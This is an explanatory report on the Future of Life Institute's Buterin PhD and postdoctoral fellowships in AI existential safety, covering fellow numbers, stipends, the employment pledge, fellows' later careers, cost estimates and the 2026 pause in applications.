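It is unclear whether Lubana took up the fellowship, or whether it paid for this work. The Future of Life Institute lists an institution for each of the other three fellows but not for him, though that could be an omission. He has reportedly since joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the date is uncertain. If he moved early, he can't have spent long on the fellowship. The employment pledge would probably not have affected him, because Goodfire isn't one of the companies racing to build AGI.

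### Were there any later fellows?

FLI lists no postdocs for 2025 or 2026. It may have chosen nobody in those rounds, or the people it chose may have turned the fellowship down.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, describes some members of its own AI fellowship as "also Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows", but it most likely meant FLI's PhD fellowship. Open Philanthropy's fellowship was for PhD students, who would not normally be eligible for a postdoc.

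## How does it compare with the PhD fellowship, and where do both stand now?

FLI launched the postdoctoral fellowship together with a PhD fellowship also named after Buterin. The PhD fellowship has about four times as many fellows. Its stipend is half as large, but the fellowship lasts longer and also covers tuition.

| | PhD fellowship | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Students in a PhD programme or applying to one | Researchers who have finished a PhD |
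| Length | Five years, extension possible | Three years, renewed annually |
| Annual stipend in the US, UK and Canada | Up to $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Tuition and fees | FLI pays | Not applicable |
| Research fund | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Who must vouch for the applicant | All of the student's PhD advisers | A mentor at the host institution |

The PhD and postdoctoral fellowships share a donor, a definition of AI existential safety research, events for fellows and the employment pledge. FLI has now paused both. The PhD terms come from the last call, which closed on 21 November 2025. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* lists them, and Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a listing on a grant-search website, describes them at more length.

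The PhD fellowship is easier to apply for without knowing the right professor. Students can apply before any university has accepted them, and FLI refunds short-listed students' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. A first-year student still choosing an adviser needs only one professor willing to support the research. After that, all advisers must confirm their support, including any new ones. Current PhD students must also explain why their existing funding doesn't allow them to work on AI existential safety.

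One critic of this kind of funding has argued that academia has no established way to judge work on the core problems of aligning AGI, so funders shouldn't treat academic approval as a sign of success. FLI's rule gives professors a veto, which could shut out some original proposals. But PhD students need an adviser anyway, and the adviser only has to support the work.

### How many fellows are there?

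The Future of Life Institute currently lists 17 PhD fellows and four postdoctoral fellows. Eight of the PhD fellows are in the class of 2022, two are in each of the classes of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and three are in the class of 2026. One postdoc is in the class of 2022, one is in the class of 2023, and two are in the class of 2024. The classes of 2025 and 2026 have no postdocs.

The list is an imperfect record. In August 2026 it had 15 names, with Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge. By October, FLI had moved Duan to the class of 2026 at Oxford and added two other people to that class. Duan may have postponed the award or won a second one, but the list doesn't include a reason for the change.

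FLI had planned to make its 2026 PhD offers by the end of March, so it took more than four months to add the new class to its website. A postdoc from the last call could therefore still be added to the postdoc page, although none had been by late October.

Most of the difference in fellow numbers between the programmes comes from the first class and the last two. In 2023 and 2024, FLI chose four PhD fellows and three postdocs, or five and three if Duan is counted in the 2023 class. The numbers are so small that a couple of people turning down offers could change the comparison for a given year.

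### Where did the PhD fellows go?

Only the class of 2022 is far enough along for its members' careers to be informative. Four of the eight members have taken jobs at companies named in the employment pledge.

Johannes Treutlein has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. He does alignment stress-testing, which involves looking for flaws in the company's own safety methods. Erik Jones was also a researcher at Anthropic by April 2025, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025).

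Erik Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team in February 2025. The MATS page *Erik Jenner* describes his focus as AI control, limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. He has also worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

The fourth is Alexander Pan. On his website as of March 2026, Pan wrote that he was working on safety at xAI while finishing his PhD at Berkeley. He also thanked FLI for its fellowship, but it is unclear whether FLI was still paying him.

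Two others became professors. Zhijing Jin is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her research includes work on how AI might enable authoritarian rule, according to Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin*. Stephen Casper is an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard. He spent part of his PhD as a research resident at the UK government's AI safety institute, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025).

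Usman Anwar was still a final-year PhD student at Cambridge in April 2026. He invited readers of his personal website to pitch him ideas for what to do next. Cynthia Chen's current job is unclear, because FLI still lists her at ETH Zurich with a biography written before she started there.

So of the first class, four are at AI companies, two are professors, one is a student and one is unknown. None of the seven whose jobs are known works mainly for a government or a non-profit. In the later classes, Duan is doing his doctorate while working at the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, on cooperation between China and other countries on AI safety, according to Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan*. FLI lists the other eight at universities, but this is weak evidence of where they are now because it still lists Treutlein, Jenner and Jones at Berkeley.

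### What do these moves show about the pledge?

FLI's worry about losing people to AI companies is realistic. It funded eight students to work on AI safety at universities, and within four years half of them had joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI.

At least three of the four took safety jobs, which FLI would now count as losses and supporters of company safety work would count as successes. Who is right depends on whether safety work at these companies does more harm than good, and we can't tell that from the moves.

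The current pledge came too late to bind any of the four. FLI does not mention any former fellows in its explanation of the pledge, though the timing would fit if FLI had introduced it because of them.

Their careers also show why the pledge's unclear wording about people who leave early could matter. Five years of funding from autumn 2022 would last until 2027, and all four joined their companies before then. A student who finishes a PhD early has presumably completed the fellowship, but Pan started at xAI before finishing his. If leaving early doesn't count as completing the fellowship, the pledge might not apply to someone in his position. FLI could fix this by extending the pledge to jobs people take during the fellowship.

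The pledge would make no difference to Casper, who "never has and never will work for big tech", according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. It could only change the choices of people who are less certain, and there is no good evidence yet on how many it would sway.

### Why are there so few postdocs?

FLI does not explain the gap on either programme's page, so any explanation is a guess.

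The most convincing explanation is that people in this field often don't need a postdoc. None of the PhD fellows FLI lists appears on its list of postdocs. Casper seems to have gone straight from his PhD to a faculty job, and several of the others went to companies before their five years were up. A new PhD in machine learning can often earn several times $80,000 at an AI company. FLI's offer to students is more competitive, because the PhD fellowship covers tuition and pays a stipend similar to what a PhD programme would offer.

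Suitable candidates may also have been scarce at first. AI existential safety was a small field in 2021, and many more people could start a PhD in it than had already finished one. Stiennon, the first postdoc, had a PhD in topology. Any shortage should have eased as more people finished relevant PhDs, but FLI lists no postdocs for the last two rounds.

Having to find a mentor first probably discourages some people too. A postdoc has to persuade a professor to take them on before knowing whether they will get the funding, whereas PhD applicants can go through normal admissions. FLI may also have set a higher bar for postdocs. Knowing how many people applied for the postdoctoral fellowship in each round would help to separate these explanations.

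### How much would the two programmes cost?

If all four postdocs served full three-year terms at the US rate of $90,000 a year each, they would cost FLI $1.08 million. The 17 PhD fellows would cost $4.25 million over five years at $50,000 a year each, plus tuition. Tuition varies a lot between universities, but an average of $30,000 a year per fellow would add $2.55 million.

On that assumption, the two programmes together would cost $7.88 million, just under a third of the $25 million programme that FLI announced in 2021. FLI would spread the payments over almost a decade, because five years of funding for the class of 2026 would run until 2031.

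FLI pays PhD students' tuition as well as their stipends. Once tuition reaches $40,000 a year, a student costs FLI as much per year as a postdoc and is funded for two years longer.

The estimate leaves out any overheads that universities charge, workshops, refunded application fees and FLI's own staff. But FLI will have spent less than estimated if it stopped paying fellows who left early. Treutlein, Jenner and Jones had used at most about seven of their combined fifteen years when they moved to companies, or were first listed there. Stopping their funding then would have saved around $400,000 plus tuition.

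Five of the eight fellows in the first class also had funding from Open Philanthropy. The biographies *Johannes Treutlein*, *Erik Jenner*, *Zhijing Jin* and *Xin Cynthia Chen* on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website list these four as Open Philanthropy AI Fellows, and Anwar also had funding from both organizations. FLI may have covered only part of the five fellows' costs.

### Could the PhD fellowship have grown?

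One person who helped FLI review PhD applications found most of them outstanding but noticed that they came mainly from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards, and that doing so might be a good use of donors' money.

FLI's list supports the point about universities. Six of the 17 fellows are or were at Berkeley, three are at Oxford and two are at Stanford. If talented students elsewhere hadn't heard of the fellowship, better advertising might have brought in more good applicants.

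The rest of the appraisal is weak evidence because it is one person's impression of an unknown number of applications from a single round, in a post written to thank FLI. The reviewer also could not yet know whether outstanding applications would lead to outstanding research.

Another problem with using the quality of applicants to argue for expansion is that the best applicants from the best universities are the most likely to find money elsewhere, as at least five of the first eight did. Giving them a second fellowship achieves less than funding someone who would otherwise have to work on another subject. FLI's rule that current students must show they need the money is a sensible response, but it doesn't apply in the same way to people who haven't started a PhD.

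FLI listed eight students in the first class of the PhD fellowship and has listed two or three new ones a year since.

### The 2026 pause

By 1 August 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had announced that it would take no fellowship applications that autumn. The notice, in FLI's *Fellowships*, covers both Buterin programmes and the US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships. FLI wrote that it was pausing "to reflect on the program and reassess its direction for the future". It gave no timeline and advised prospective applicants to plan accordingly.

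Missing the autumn round probably means that there will be no class of 2027, unless FLI reopens applications later than usual.

FLI does not explain the pause further on its fellowship pages. In the same notice, it praised its fellows' "deep and lasting impact" and said it was immensely proud of them, so it did not present the pause as a response to poor results. It did not mention the pledge or the small number of postdocs.

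The notice also leaves out what happens to current fellows. It concerns new applications, and nothing in it suggests that FLI will end existing awards early. But postdocs need their awards renewed each year, and PhD students must submit a short progress report each summer to keep their funding. Students who have just begun a five-year PhD would reasonably want a clear assurance that their funding will continue.

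FLI still funds some fellowships. On 17 July 2026 it published a $129,000 grant for the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy (Future of Life Institute, *Talos Network*, 2026). Another organisation runs the programme, and the grant is less than half the cost of one three-year postdoc.
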